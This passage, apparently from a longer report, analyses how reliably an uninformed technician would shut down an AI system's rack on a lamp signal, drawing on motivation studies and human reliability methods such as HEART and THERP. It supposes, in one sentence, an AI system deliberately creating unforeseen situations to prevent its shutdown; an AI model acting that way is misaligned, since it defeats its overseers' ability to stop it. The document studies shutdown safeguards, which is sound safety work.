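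Another reason is to keep the technician calm. A technician who learns what the lamp is for might refuse the job, resign, or pull the cables whenever the system does something odd. Clinical trials offer a distant parallel. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review which found that when patients know their group, those in the control group drop out more often than those getting the experimental treatment. So knowledge can make people leave, although these patients were probably disappointed rather than frightened.

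Even if some technicians would refuse the job once informed, it is better for the company to find out during hiring, when it can still fill the vacancy. An uninformed technician who works out the truth when the lamp comes on could hesitate and prevent the shutdown. A more serious objection is that informed technicians might overreact, because needless shutdowns are expensive and would lead everyone to distrust the lamp. A clear instruction to act only on the lamp would prevent much of this, and an informed technician can follow it as well as an uninformed one.

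### Does the technician's task suit blinding?

Blinding works in trials only if the blinded person's task requires no judgement about the hidden fact and someone informed is overseeing the whole trial. An assessor can tell from the X-ray alone whether a fracture has healed, and does this better without knowing which treatment the patient had. But if a patient collapses and the doctor needs to know what they took, the doctor's task depends on the hidden fact, so trials normally have a way to reveal the treatment in an emergency.

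On an uneventful night, the technician's task meets the first condition, since opening a breaker when a lamp comes on requires no view about AI. The task no longer meets it once something unexpected happens. The technician may then have to decide whether to trust the lamp when the rack is cool, wait for a customer's job to finish, or move the work elsewhere. These decisions all depend on the lamp's purpose, which the company has hidden.

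The second condition depends on the people who lit the lamp. If they can see within a minute or so that the rack is still drawing power, and can send someone else, they fill the role of the trial's informed supervisors. Nobody fills that role if they light the lamp and just assume the technician has acted. The technician also needs an equivalent of breaking the code, such as a phone number that reaches an informed person at any hour, and a rule to call it before departing from the instruction in any way.

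A company could therefore make the role suit an uninformed person by removing every decision from it, so that the technician never has to wait, move jobs or check whether the rack is hot. That would be fairly sound, but the technician would then do little that an automatic breaker could not, apart from being harder to reach over a network. Companies usually want a human at that point because a human can cope when events depart from the plan, and the technician could do that only if they knew the plan.

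## Do people work less reliably when they do not know the purpose?

Knowing what the lamp is for could motivate the technician, because people may take more care over a step they think matters. It could also help the technician understand what to do when the instruction doesn't fit the situation, such as when the lamp is on but the rack is cool.

A company can give workers motive and understanding separately. Telling them "People could die if you skip this" provides a motive but almost no understanding, while a technician who knows exactly what the rack runs may still be too bored to look at the lamp. Decent experiments on motive suggest that people who don't know the purpose do less work, but not clearly worse work. The evidence on understanding is mostly anecdotal, although understanding probably matters more for someone like the technician.

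### Labelling cells without knowing what they are

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Their job was to click as close as possible to the centre of each of the 90 cells in an image, which took about five minutes per image. They earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image.

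Chandler and Kapelner randomly split the workers into three groups. They thanked the first group for its help and said that the labels would help researchers identify tumour cells. They did not tell the second group the purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". The third group got the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that its labels would not be kept. Everyone had to watch a training video and pass a quiz before starting.

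| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in the group | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre (average per worker) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Telling people the purpose increased how much work they did. The share who labelled five or more images rose by 8.5 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a quarter. Participation rose by 4 to 5 points.

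The effect on accuracy is much less clear. In Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis, workers who knew the purpose were 0.7 points more accurate than those who were told nothing, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 4 points better. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points among workers who expected their labels to be thrown away, and that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

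The table shows a larger gap between the first two groups, 2.5 points, because it counts each worker once, while the main analysis counts each image. People who labelled more than ten images became much sloppier, and the informed group labelled more images, so the workers who labelled the most probably lowered its average. For a technician who will act only once, the average per worker is arguably the better guide. Attrition may also hide some of the benefit. Chandler and Kapelner could measure accuracy only for people who labelled something, and if the least careful workers in the uninformed group were more likely to leave, those who stayed would look better than the group as a whole. Stating the purpose may well improve accuracy slightly, but this experiment doesn't establish this.

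People who are not told the purpose may also guess one. One worker in the uninformed group assumed that the "objects" were cells, and another suggested that the method would be useful in pathology. These workers had no reason to think their labels were worthless, unlike the group with the warning. Chandler and Kapelner point out that people have no incentive to be careful if nobody will check their work.

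This is fairly good news for a company with a cover story, because a supposed cooling fault still gives the technician a reason to isolate the rack properly. The technician would lose more motivation by coming to believe the lamp meant nothing, for instance because it had come on three times and the rack had been fine each time. But Chandler and Kapelner did not give any group a false purpose, so we can't tell from their experiment how well a cover story motivates people compared with the truth.

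The result applies most directly to annotators who label data under meaningless code names, since their job is almost the same as the one in the study. It suggests that an AI developer that won't say what the labels are for will get fewer labels for its money, and perhaps slightly worse ones. But the result concerns only effort, because marking the centre of a cell requires no view about what the label is for. Annotators do need such a view to decide whether a joke about hitting a colleague counts as a threat.

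### Work that nobody looks at

Chandler and Kapelner were partly following up a laboratory study, *Man's search for meaning*, in which Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters. Students earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each one after that, and they chose when to stop. In one group, students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. In another, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them. In the third, the experimenter fed them straight into a shredder.

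Students completed an average of 9.03 sheets when the experimenter acknowledged their work, 6.77 when the experimenter ignored it, and 6.34 when it went into the shredder. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so being ignored was about as discouraging as watching the work being destroyed. The ignored students could easily have cheated, but the researchers checked their sheets afterwards and found that none had.

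In a second experiment, 40 Harvard students assembled Lego figures for steadily falling pay. They built 10.6 on average when the finished figures stood on the desk, and 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart while they built the next.

Nobody told these students what the letters or figures were for, so the study is more about recognition and visible results than about knowing a purpose. It is still relevant to the technician, who might isolate a rack correctly and never hear about it again. A company could have someone call to say that the rack was off in time, which would acknowledge the work without revealing anything.

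The samples were small, and the researchers measured how long people were willing to carry on, not how reliably they worked. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated a different early experiment of Ariely's, on deadlines, and did not get the original result. This justifies some caution in general, but it isn't evidence against the Lego study. The results of Chandler and Kapelner's much larger experiment were broadly consistent with the Lego study. Giving people a purpose made them do more, but warning them that the work was pointless did not make them do significantly less than telling them nothing.

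### Reminding people of what they already know

The psychologist Adam Grant has run several field experiments on people who could see or work out whom their job helped. In one, by Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2006), some callers at a fundraising organisation briefly met a person who had benefited from their work. A month later, they were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money than before. Other callers, who only read a letter from the same person and discussed it among themselves, did not improve significantly. If this holds more widely, a paragraph in the manual may do little to motivate technicians, because it is more like the letter than the meeting.

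Grant also studied lifeguards, who, like the technician, spend most of their time waiting. *The significance of task significance* (2008) reports that an intervention stressing the importance of their work made lifeguards more dedicated and helpful. The effect seemed to come from a stronger sense that their work made a difference to others and that others valued it. But the lifeguards already knew the purpose of their work, so the study does not show how people perform without that knowledge. Dedication and helpfulness are also only indirect evidence of how fast someone would notice a drowning swimmer.

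Hand-washing is closer to a safety step, since it is quick, easy to skip, and protects somebody else from an invisible hazard. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, put signs above 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. Some signs said that hand hygiene prevents "you" from catching diseases, others said "patients" instead, and the rest said only "Gel in, wash out". Cleaning staff weighed the contents of the dispensers to measure how much people used in the two weeks before the signs went up and the two weeks after.

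Use rose from 37% of a dispenser's contents to 54% where the signs mentioned patients, but it hardly changed with the bare instruction (38% to 40%) or the appeal to self-interest (35% to 34%). So a reason helped only if staff found it convincing. Grant and Hofmann suspect that health workers overestimate their own immunity but not their patients'. A cover story about overheated servers may be similarly weak if the technician thinks that servers can tolerate the heat.

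Nine months later, Grant and Hofmann tested the two signs that gave a reason on eight units of the same hospital. Trained nurses secretly watched whether staff washed their hands before and after touching patients. Compliance rose from 81% to 89% on the four units with the patient sign and stayed at 80% on the other four. The 245 observations made after the signs went up are weaker evidence than 245 independent ones would be, because they came from only eight units, and people on the same unit share habits and managers.

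The gain also varied by job. Doctors improved from 72% to 93% and nurses from 80% to 88%, though the nurses' gain fell just short of statistical significance. Ancillary staff, who included technicians and people who move patients, stayed at 89%. This is weak evidence, because there were few observations of them and they were already doing well, but they are the group most like the technician.

Later studies of hand-washing are less encouraging. Mobekk and Stokke (2020) tested signs on visitors to a Norwegian hospital. A sign saying that people here use disinfectant did not work significantly better when it added that disinfectant protects your relatives. Grant and Hofmann had tested their signs for only two weeks at a time, so they worried that staff would stop noticing them and suggested rotating the messages. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* (2019) tested roughly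 that idea in 58 units of nine US veterans' hospitals, changing the signs weekly, monthly or never. Becker's Hospital Review reported that frequent changes made no difference overall, in *Changing reminder signs did not influence hand hygiene adherence, study finds*.

Surveys also point to a modest link. *Outcomes of Meaningful Work*, a meta-analysis, found small to moderate correlations between how meaningful people find their work and how well they say they perform. It gives a range of correlations for a group of outcomes that includes performance, and the top of that range, 0.33, would account for about 11% of the variation between people. Performing well may also make people find their work more meaningful.

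Apart from Chandler and Kapelner, all these researchers either reminded people of a purpose they more or less knew or showed them that their work had an effect. So there is less evidence on withholding a purpose than the number of studies suggests.

### Feynman at Oak Ridge

People could do all of these tasks correctly without knowing their purpose. The best-known story about a task that required knowing the purpose comes from Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to Oak Ridge to check the plant's safety. Feynman explains in *Los Alamos From Below* that people at the plant were learning to separate uranium-235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium.

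The danger was an accidental chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others, and if enough material is close together the reaction sustains itself. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and knew that the plant would never have that much purified material in one place, so it thought there was no danger. But water slows neutrons down, which makes them far more effective. In solution, by Feynman's estimate, a hundredth of the amount could be enough to start a reaction that would kill people nearby. (Workers at Tokaimura in Japan caused an accident of this kind in 1999.)

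The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem when he saw staff wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. Feynman then went through the whole plant and found that the problem was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the many more on the other side of the same wall.

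The boxes show why a rule may not be enough. A careful worker could obey a limit on the number of boxes in a room and still stack more next door. A worker who knows that neutrons go through walls has a reason to check the other side, but may still not do so reliably. Segrè knew about neutrons and missed the boxes.

A colonel ordered Feynman, through his escort, to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain. The colonel agreed. Feynman says that staff then formed groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

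Feynman has a stake in this story. He told it long after the war, he is its hero, and the Army's side appears only in his version. He also offers no evidence that Oak Ridge would have failed to follow a clear set of rules, because nobody tried giving it one. His remedies were rather simple: put cadmium in the solutions to absorb neutrons, and keep the boxes a certain distance apart.

He was speaking to company managers, technical staff and officers, not to the people pushing the containers. The story therefore supports explaining a hazard to those who design the work and write the rules. It is weaker evidence that everyone who follows the rules needs the explanation, although the argument applies to anyone who faces a case the rules do not cover.

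Feynman taught the people at the plant about neutrons. Knowing about the hazard, rather than the uranium's ultimate purpose, made the plant safer. Likewise, a technician could know little about AI and still know that nothing on the rack may be moved to another machine.

### The computing group

In Feynman's other story, young soldiers with engineering ability ran calculations for the bomb on IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos. The Army had told them nothing about what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to give them a lecture on what they were calculating and why, and the group then did nine problems in three months.

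Feynman's own account suggests that telling the group the purpose was not the only cause of this ninefold increase in speed, although he says it was. He had just replaced a supervisor who was so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The group also began running two or three problems at once, using cards of different colours. Even if this tripled its output, which is a generous estimate because the problems got in each other's way, a threefold gain would remain. Some of that must be due to better supervision and practice, and there is no way to tell how much is due to the lecture.

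The lecture probably did motivate the soldiers, who were excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war and started working at night without supervision. But a later episode is better evidence of understanding. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had to finish one urgent calculation in about a month and was supposed to run nothing else. Feynman was away for three days after his wife died. When he came back, he found white, blue and yellow cards going through the machines and objected that they were supposed to run only one problem. The soldiers told him to get out and wait for an explanation.

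The soldiers were still working on only one problem. Previously, when somebody found a mistake, the group had to go back and repeat the work. But the soldiers had noticed that an error on one card affects only its neighbours in the next cycle, and then spreads slowly through the pack of about 50. So they ran a small pack of the ten or so cards around the error. The small pack went through the machines faster, caught up with the main pack and replaced the bad cards, and the group finished in time.

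Someone who knew only the rule "one colour of card at a time" could not have done this, and a supervisor who enforced the rule would have stopped it. The soldiers could depart from the usual procedure because they knew what it was meant to achieve. The same freedom can be more dangerous in a safety role than in a calculation, where a mistaken shortcut wastes time. A technician with a theory about why the lamp is wrong could leave the rack running. Understanding the purpose lets people improvise well, but it may also make them more willing to improvise when they shouldn't.

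### A signal that comes once in years

How much all this matters for the technician depends on how often a shutdown goes to plan. Let $u$ be the chance that something unexpected happens on the night, such as a cool rack or a call from a manager. Let $f_1$ be the chance that the technician fails when everything goes to plan, and $f_2$ the chance of failure when it does not. The overall chance of failure is

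$$(1-u)f_1 + u f_2$$

Motive should mainly reduce $f_1$, and understanding should mainly reduce $f_2$. Suppose an uninformed technician has an $f_1$ of 2% and an $f_2$ of 50%, and $u$ is 10%. The shutdown then fails 6.8% of the time. Motivation that halves $f_1$ lowers this to 5.9%, while understanding that cuts $f_2$ to 20% lowers it to 3.8%. But if only one shutdown in a hundred involves a surprise, motivation helps more. It lowers the failure rate from about 2.5% to 1.5%, while understanding lowers it only to 2.2%.

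These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of $u$. It is probably not tiny, because people writing instructions for an emergency that has never happened are unlikely to foresee everything. If the AI system or someone acting for it is trying to prevent the shutdown, they will deliberately create situations the instructions don't cover.

The experiments are mostly about something like $f_1$, and even there the fit is poor. People labelled more images, built more Lego figures and used more soap, but a technician can't isolate one rack more often by trying harder. What the technician needs is to notice the lamp after hundreds of uneventful nights, get up, and finish both steps instead of stopping at the breaker. Chandler and Kapelner's workers did their task within minutes of hearing its purpose, Grant and Hofmann's signs were up for two weeks, and the fundraising callers' improvement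 was measured after a month. A technician might have heard the explanation three years ago. So one should not take the 8.5-point gain in high-output workers, or any other figure from these studies, as an estimate of how much more reliable an informed technician would be. (Some methods of human reliability analysis do include a multiplier for meaningless tasks.)

Motivation can also make technicians less reliable when they don't know the real purpose. A lazy technician who believes the cover story just isolates the rack, which is exactly what the company needs. A more conscientious one may first move the jobs to a neighbouring rack, because they are working hard towards the wrong goal.

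## How can the chance of failure be estimated?

Human reliability analysis can give a rough estimate. HEART, one of its best-known methods, gives about a 7% chance that an uninformed technician who is used to the lamp will fail to isolate the rack. The estimate is about 41% the first time the lamp comes on for a real shutdown, compared with about 12% for an informed technician. Nobody has checked these numbers against real technicians, and another analyst could easily get very different ones. The calculation is more useful for comparing arrangements. For example, it shows that a company may gain little by adding more people who all believe the same cover story.

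### From a job to a number

An analysis produces a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a task on one occasion. The methods differ in their details, but the analyst usually works through five steps:

1. Define the failure, including how long the person has to act.
2. Break the task into the things the person must notice, decide and do.
3. Choose a base rate, the chance of failure under ordinary conditions, from a published table.
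4. Adjust the base rate for error-producing conditions, which are circumstances such as time pressure that multiply the chance of error.
5. If several people or actions back each other up, allow for dependence between them.

The estimated chance of failure can depend heavily on how success is defined. If success means "the rack is off within five minutes", then a technician who first moves the rack's jobs to the next rack has succeeded, even though the AI system is still running. Only an analyst who knows what the shutdown is for would count that as a failure. The estimates below leave this error out because they cover only the simpler failure to isolate the rack in time.

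The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the task. The technician has to notice the lamp, decide to act on it, open the breaker and pull the cables. Treating all this as one routine task with a 2% failure rate gives an estimate of 2%, but assigning 2% to each of the four steps gives 7.8%, because all four have to go right. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, a large test of these methods, found that several of them lacked guidance on how far to divide a task.

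### The technician in HEART

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, list its uses in nuclear plants, hospitals, railways and offshore engineering. (Williams invented the method.) It consists mainly of two tables. One gives base rates for nine types of task, and the other gives multipliers for 38 error-producing conditions. The multiplier is the most that a condition should increase the chance of failure, so the analyst also judges how much of it applies. The formula is

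$$P = B \times \prod_i \big[(M_i - 1)\,q_i + 1\big]$$

where $B$ is the base rate, $M_i$ is the multiplier for condition $i$, and $q_i$ is the proportion of it that applies, from 0 to 1. A condition that doesn't apply at all contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing. One that applies fully contributes its whole multiplier.

*Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) studies workers who cut the power to a line before maintenance, which is close to the technician's job. For the step of checking that the line is dead, it suggests the task type "routine, highly practiced, and rapid task involving a relatively low skill level", with a base rate of 0.02. This description also seems to fit opening a breaker and pulling some cables.

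Two of HEART's conditions relate to not knowing the purpose. One is a mismatch between perceived and real risk. The technician wrongly thinks that a few servers are in danger, but this belief gives them a reason to act, so applying half of this condition seems reasonable. The other is a task with little or no intrinsic meaning. A third condition, unfamiliarity with an important but rare or new situation, matters the first time the lamp comes on for real. The technician has switched off many racks before, though never because of this lamp, so 30% is a plausible proportion for this condition.

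| | Published value | Proportion applied | Factor | Chance of failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, low-skill task | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | ×4 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Little or no meaning in the task | ×1.4 | 100% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Unfamiliar situation | ×17 | 30% | 5.8 | 0.41 |

An informed technician also faces an unfamiliar situation, but knows the risk and understands the purpose of the task. The estimated chance of failure is then 0.02 × 5.8, or about 0.12.

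Applying the "meaning" condition in full is probably too harsh, since the cover story gives the task some meaning. But leaving the condition out only lowers the estimate from 0.07 to 0.05.

By this estimate, the uninformed technician is 3.5 times as likely to fail as the informed one. This ratio is the product of the two factors (2.5 × 1.4) that the analyst included because the technician was uninformed, so it is not a new finding about technicians.

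HEART's base rate for this type of task is uncertain, lying between 0.007 and 0.045. With the same multipliers, the chance of failure at the first real alarm ranges from 14% to 91% for the uninformed technician and from 4% to 26% for the informed one. These ranges overlap, but an analyst comparing two people at the same task would normally use the same base rate for both.

These values are worth checking in more than one source because copies of the tables contain misprints. Aghaei and colleagues print the lower end of that range as 0.07, which is higher than the base rate. HFIDTC (2003), a British review of human-factors methods, prints the correct range but omits one task type, which moves several rates to the wrong row. A reader who looked up the routine task there would find 0.09 instead of 0.02, and would estimate the technician's ordinary chance of failure at 32% instead of 7%.

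### How much of this is judgment?

The proportions above are guesses. Other analysts could defend quite different ones:

| | Optimistic | As above | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mismatch applied | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Lack of meaning applied | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliarity applied | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Uninformed, used to the lamp | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Uninformed, first real alarm | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1 (calculated as 1.19) |
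| Informed, first real alarm | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The uninformed technician does worse than the informed one in every column simply because the two conditions that separate them can only increase the chance of failure. Telling the technician the truth would prevent about 3 failures in 100 first alarms in the optimistic column and nearly 80 in the pessimistic one.

The pessimistic column also contains an impossible probability, which happens in real analyses too. In *Estimating the impact of label design* (Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), eight experienced nurses used HEART on a simulated task, giving intravenous drugs in a neonatal intensive care unit. With drug labels that looked alike, the calculated chance of error was 1.33, which the researchers capped at 1. The nurses had thought that two different conditions could describe the labels, and when the researchers used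 the other one, the result was 0.57.

The same problem arises with the technician. HEART has a separate condition for "a mismatch between an operator's model of the world" and the designer's, with a multiplier of 8. A cover story deliberately creates this mismatch. If half of this condition applies and it replaces the risk mismatch, the ordinary chance of failure is about 13% instead of 7%. Including both conditions would give about 32%, but would probably count one false belief twice.

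Bell and Williams also added a multiplier of 2.4 for the difference between the best time of day, around 4 p.m., and the worst, around 3 a.m. If the first real alarm comes at 3 a.m., the uninformed technician's chance of failure rises from 41% to 97%. It is hard to believe that almost every technician would fail to open a breaker. The estimate is probably too high because it multiplies several factors together, even if each is plausible alone.

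The choice of task type could matter even more. HEART's base rate is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task that someone performs at speed "with no real idea of the likely consequences". It is 0.0004 for a completely familiar one in which the person is "totally aware of the implications of failure". The first rate is more than a thousand times the second, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from knowing the consequences, because the people in the second description are also highly trained and motivated, do the task several times an hour and have time to correct mistakes.

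Aghaei and colleagues try to improve the judgments by asking experts to estimate each proportion and say how sure they are, then combining the two answers mathematically. This makes sense when some experts know the work better than others. It helps less with the technician, because no expert has watched many people respond to a lamp whose purpose they didn't know.

### Where do the multipliers come from?

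Bell and Williams checked HEART's multipliers against newer research. They searched about 25,000 papers for experiments with usable data on errors, at least ten people in each experimental condition and participants who resembled the working population. Only 180 papers qualified. Bell and Williams kept 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, revised six slightly and added two, for time of day and distraction.

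Bell and Williams revised six multipliers, none of which was among the three used for the technician. But they kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to contradict it. They say there is not enough quantitative information on tasks with little meaning, so they kept the ×1.4 for those tasks without really testing it.

The cell-labelling experiment by Chandler and Kapelner offers a crude comparison. On average, workers who didn't know the purpose missed the centre of a cell about 1.1 times as often as workers who did, and workers who expected their labels to be thrown away missed it about 1.2 times as often. A multiplier of at most 1.4 looks about right next to these figures, though marking a cell three pixels off centre is a much milder failure than ignoring a lamp. The experiment also did not test the risk mismatch, which accounts for most of HEART's gap between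 the two technicians.

### The same task in SPAR-H

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC's analysts use, has only two base rates, 0.01 for diagnosis (any thinking the task requires) and 0.001 for action. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace the first to an older estimate for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to work out what is wrong. The second matches a 1970s estimate of how often people operate a switch by mistake after making the right decision.

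In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) count even the simple process of deciding to act as diagnosis, and they want a justification from any analyst who leaves it out. They would not normally let a company use a rate of 0.001 on the grounds that the technician only has to open a breaker, because the technician must first notice the lamp and believe it. With diagnosis and action both included, the chance of failure is about 0.011, roughly half of HEART's base rate.

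The analyst then considers eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes. None is specifically about knowing what a task is for, and the closest is probably training. In the 1995 version of SPAR-H, poor training multiplied the chance of failure by 5 for experienced staff and by 10 for inexperienced staff, which would give the technician 5.5% or 11%. These figures are close to HEART's 7% but hardly confirm it, because an analyst has to decide that not knowing the purpose is as bad as poor training.

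An analyst who doesn't want to make that leap can rate the factor as "insufficient information". SPAR-H then treats it as normal, so the technician's chance of failure stays at 1.1%. The rule is reasonable for a method that engineers use on thousands of well-understood tasks. For an unwitting link, though, it means that the less anyone knows about the effects of secrecy, the lower the estimated chance of failure.

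### Three people with the same cover story

An obvious remedy for an unreliable technician is to add more. Suppose that if the rack is still drawing power after five minutes, a lamp comes on for a second technician, who can cut power to the whole row. Five minutes later, a third can cut power to the room. All three believe the lamps signal a cooling fault. The AI system keeps running only if all three fail.

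If each of the three technicians fails 7% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.07³, or roughly once in 2,900 shutdowns. This estimate holds only if whatever made the first technician fail has no bearing on the other two.

HEART has no way of dealing with dependence, so analysts need to borrow one. The usual choice comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which has five levels of dependence. If $k$ is the chance that a person fails when nothing has gone wrong before, then under high dependence the chance that they fail after the previous person has failed is

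$$\frac{1+k}{2}$$

which is halfway between $k$ and certainty. For the technicians this is 0.535, so all three fail with probability 0.07 × 0.535 × 0.535, or about 0.02.

| Dependence | Chance that the next person fails after a failure | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: $k$ | 7% | 0.03% |
| Low: $(1+19k)/20$ | 12% | 0.1% |
| Moderate: $(1+6k)/7$ | 20% | 0.3% |
| High: $(1+k)/2$ | 54% | 2% |
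| Complete: 1 | 100% | 7% |

Under high dependence, the three technicians together fail about 58 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The second and third technicians still lower the chance of failure from 7% to 2%, but they help far less than their number suggests.

People who never meet, talk to each other or copy each other can still fail together if the same circumstances mislead all of them.

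Take the invented figures from the discussion of surprises, where an uninformed technician fails on 2% of ordinary nights and on 50% of the one night in ten that brings a surprise. The overall 6.8% is almost the same as HEART's 7%. Now suppose that the surprise is a cool rack, and that on any given night the three technicians make up their minds quite separately. The chance that all three fail is

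$$0.9 \times 0.02^3 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.0125$$

This is about 40 times the 0.0003 obtained by cubing 6.8%. Nearly all of the chance that all three fail comes from nights when the rack is cool. If the first technician fails, it is probably one of those nights, so the second is probably also looking at a cool rack with the same wrong idea of what it means. The second technician's chance of failure therefore rises from 6.8% to 37%, and if they also fail, the third's rises to 49%.

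The three technicians' failures are dependent here because their ignorance leaves them with the same explanation, which fails in the same situations for each of them. Informed technicians can share a weakness too. They might all believe the same forged message, but they would not be misled by a cool rack.

So a company should care about who the extra people are, not only how many there are. At a first real alarm, when each uninformed technician fails about 41% of the time, three of them under high dependence all fail about 20% of the time. If the third is instead an informed technician, who fails about 12% of the time independently of the others, the figure falls to about 3%. Full independence is an optimistic assumption, but even low dependence would raise the figure only to about 5%. Giving each technician a different cover story might also help a little, since a cool rack would no longer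 mislead all three, but the company would have to keep track of three stories.

### Can anyone measure dependence?

THERP's levels have less scientific support than they appear to. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the values have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them once there were data, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

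Yang and Park rewrite the five equations as one:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = a + (1-a)k$$

Here $a$ is the degree of dependence. THERP's low, moderate and high levels correspond to 5%, about 14% and 50%. In the cool rack example, dependence is about 33% between the first and second technicians, and 46% between the second and third. So THERP's high level is a little pessimistic for that example, but closer than its moderate level.

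With the equation in this form, one can estimate $a$ by counting how often people fail at one step and then at the next. Yang and Park did this with students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. In the eight pairs of steps they list, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. All eight are above THERP's moderate level, and they vary so widely that Yang and Park doubt a single level could represent them.

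These results are preliminary and come from very small counts. One of the two values of 100% comes from a single student out of 16, who failed at one step and then at the next. The list includes only pairs of steps where at least one student failed at both, so it doesn't show how often there was no sign of dependence. Yang and Park also assumed that, without dependence, a student would fail at a step only 0.1% of the time, which attributes almost every double failure to dependence. For the pair with the lowest value, assuming 7% instead would reduce the estimate from 20% to 14%.

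A more basic difference is that each student performed both steps. Someone who has misunderstood the first step of a procedure may well misunderstand the next, but a different person performing the next step would not necessarily misunderstand it. We therefore can't use Yang and Park's study to estimate how dependent three technicians would be. But a company could use the study's method on its own staff, if it could stage enough alarms.

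They found that dependence tended to be lower when the two steps took place in different areas of the screen. By analogy, a company might reduce dependence by giving the second technician a different kind of signal, or at least a different place to look. But if both technicians still think in terms of cooling faults, moving the lamp would not correct the belief that misleads them.

### How well do predictions match real crews?

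The NRC's international study is the best test of whether human reliability analysis can predict what people do. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with accidents on a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen predictions, using methods including HEART, THERP and SPAR-H. They estimated the chance of 15 possible failures without seeing the crews' results, and the assessors did not see those results until they had finished reviewing the predictions.

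Each accident had an easy and a difficult version. In one accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was affected and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the easy version, but 7 of the 14 failed in the difficult version, where some of the radiation readings that normally point to the broken tube were missing.

The crews had the same task in both versions, and they were trained professionals who understood its purpose. So even among informed people, a missing or misleading cue can turn a task that everyone manages into one that half of them fail. This is a reason not to expect too much from telling the technician the truth. It is also a reason to treat the cool rack as a serious problem, since an uninformed technician has even less to rely on when the usual signs are wrong.

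The predictions were of mixed quality. Different methods gave very different probabilities for the same failure, even though the analysts had detailed descriptions of each accident. Some estimates were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, partly because the analysts had neglected diagnosis. Many analyses ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty or made hard and easy tasks look too similar. No method was consistently the best or consistently cautious, so a company can't rely on any one of them to err on the safe side.

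Fourteen crews are too few to check small probabilities of failure. Even if crews failed at a task 19% of the time, all fourteen would succeed about one time in twenty. The NRC therefore gave more weight to the difficult tasks, where some crews failed, and to whether analysts had foreseen the reasons for those failures.

The analysts who did best at this described how a crew might go wrong, step by step, instead of only rating a list of conditions. In a different accident, faulty instruments hid that the steam generators were running dry. Some crews were so absorbed in following a procedure to restore the water supply that they did not stop to think about the levels. A company can use a description like that to see what to fix, though the NRC found that richer descriptions did not necessarily lead to better estimates.

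The study found THERP's approach to dependence too pessimistic. Some crews failed to start an emergency cooling procedure before the steam generators ran dry. Most analysts expected that a crew that had failed at this point would probably fail again, but all of these crews started the procedure before the reactor core would have been damaged. By then the situation had changed, and the crews had new information.

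New information helped the crews because they understood the reactor. In a company with three technicians, the second and third could also learn something new. They might see that the lamp has been on for five minutes and that a colleague has done nothing about it. But they would interpret this with the cover story in mind, and a rack that is still cool after ten minutes looks even more like one with a broken sensor. A message such as "This is not a sensor fault, cut the power now" would reduce the dependence more, and it need not reveal anything about AI.

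The methods did better in older tests. HFIDTC describes one by the human-factors researcher Barry Kirwan, in which 30 assessors used HEART, THERP or a third method to estimate error rates that were already known. The estimates of 23 assessors correlated significantly with the real rates. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues report an average precision of 72% for the same test. An estimate usually counts as precise in such tests if it is within a factor of ten of the true value, so an estimate of 7% would be precise whether a technician really fails 0.7% or 70% of the time.

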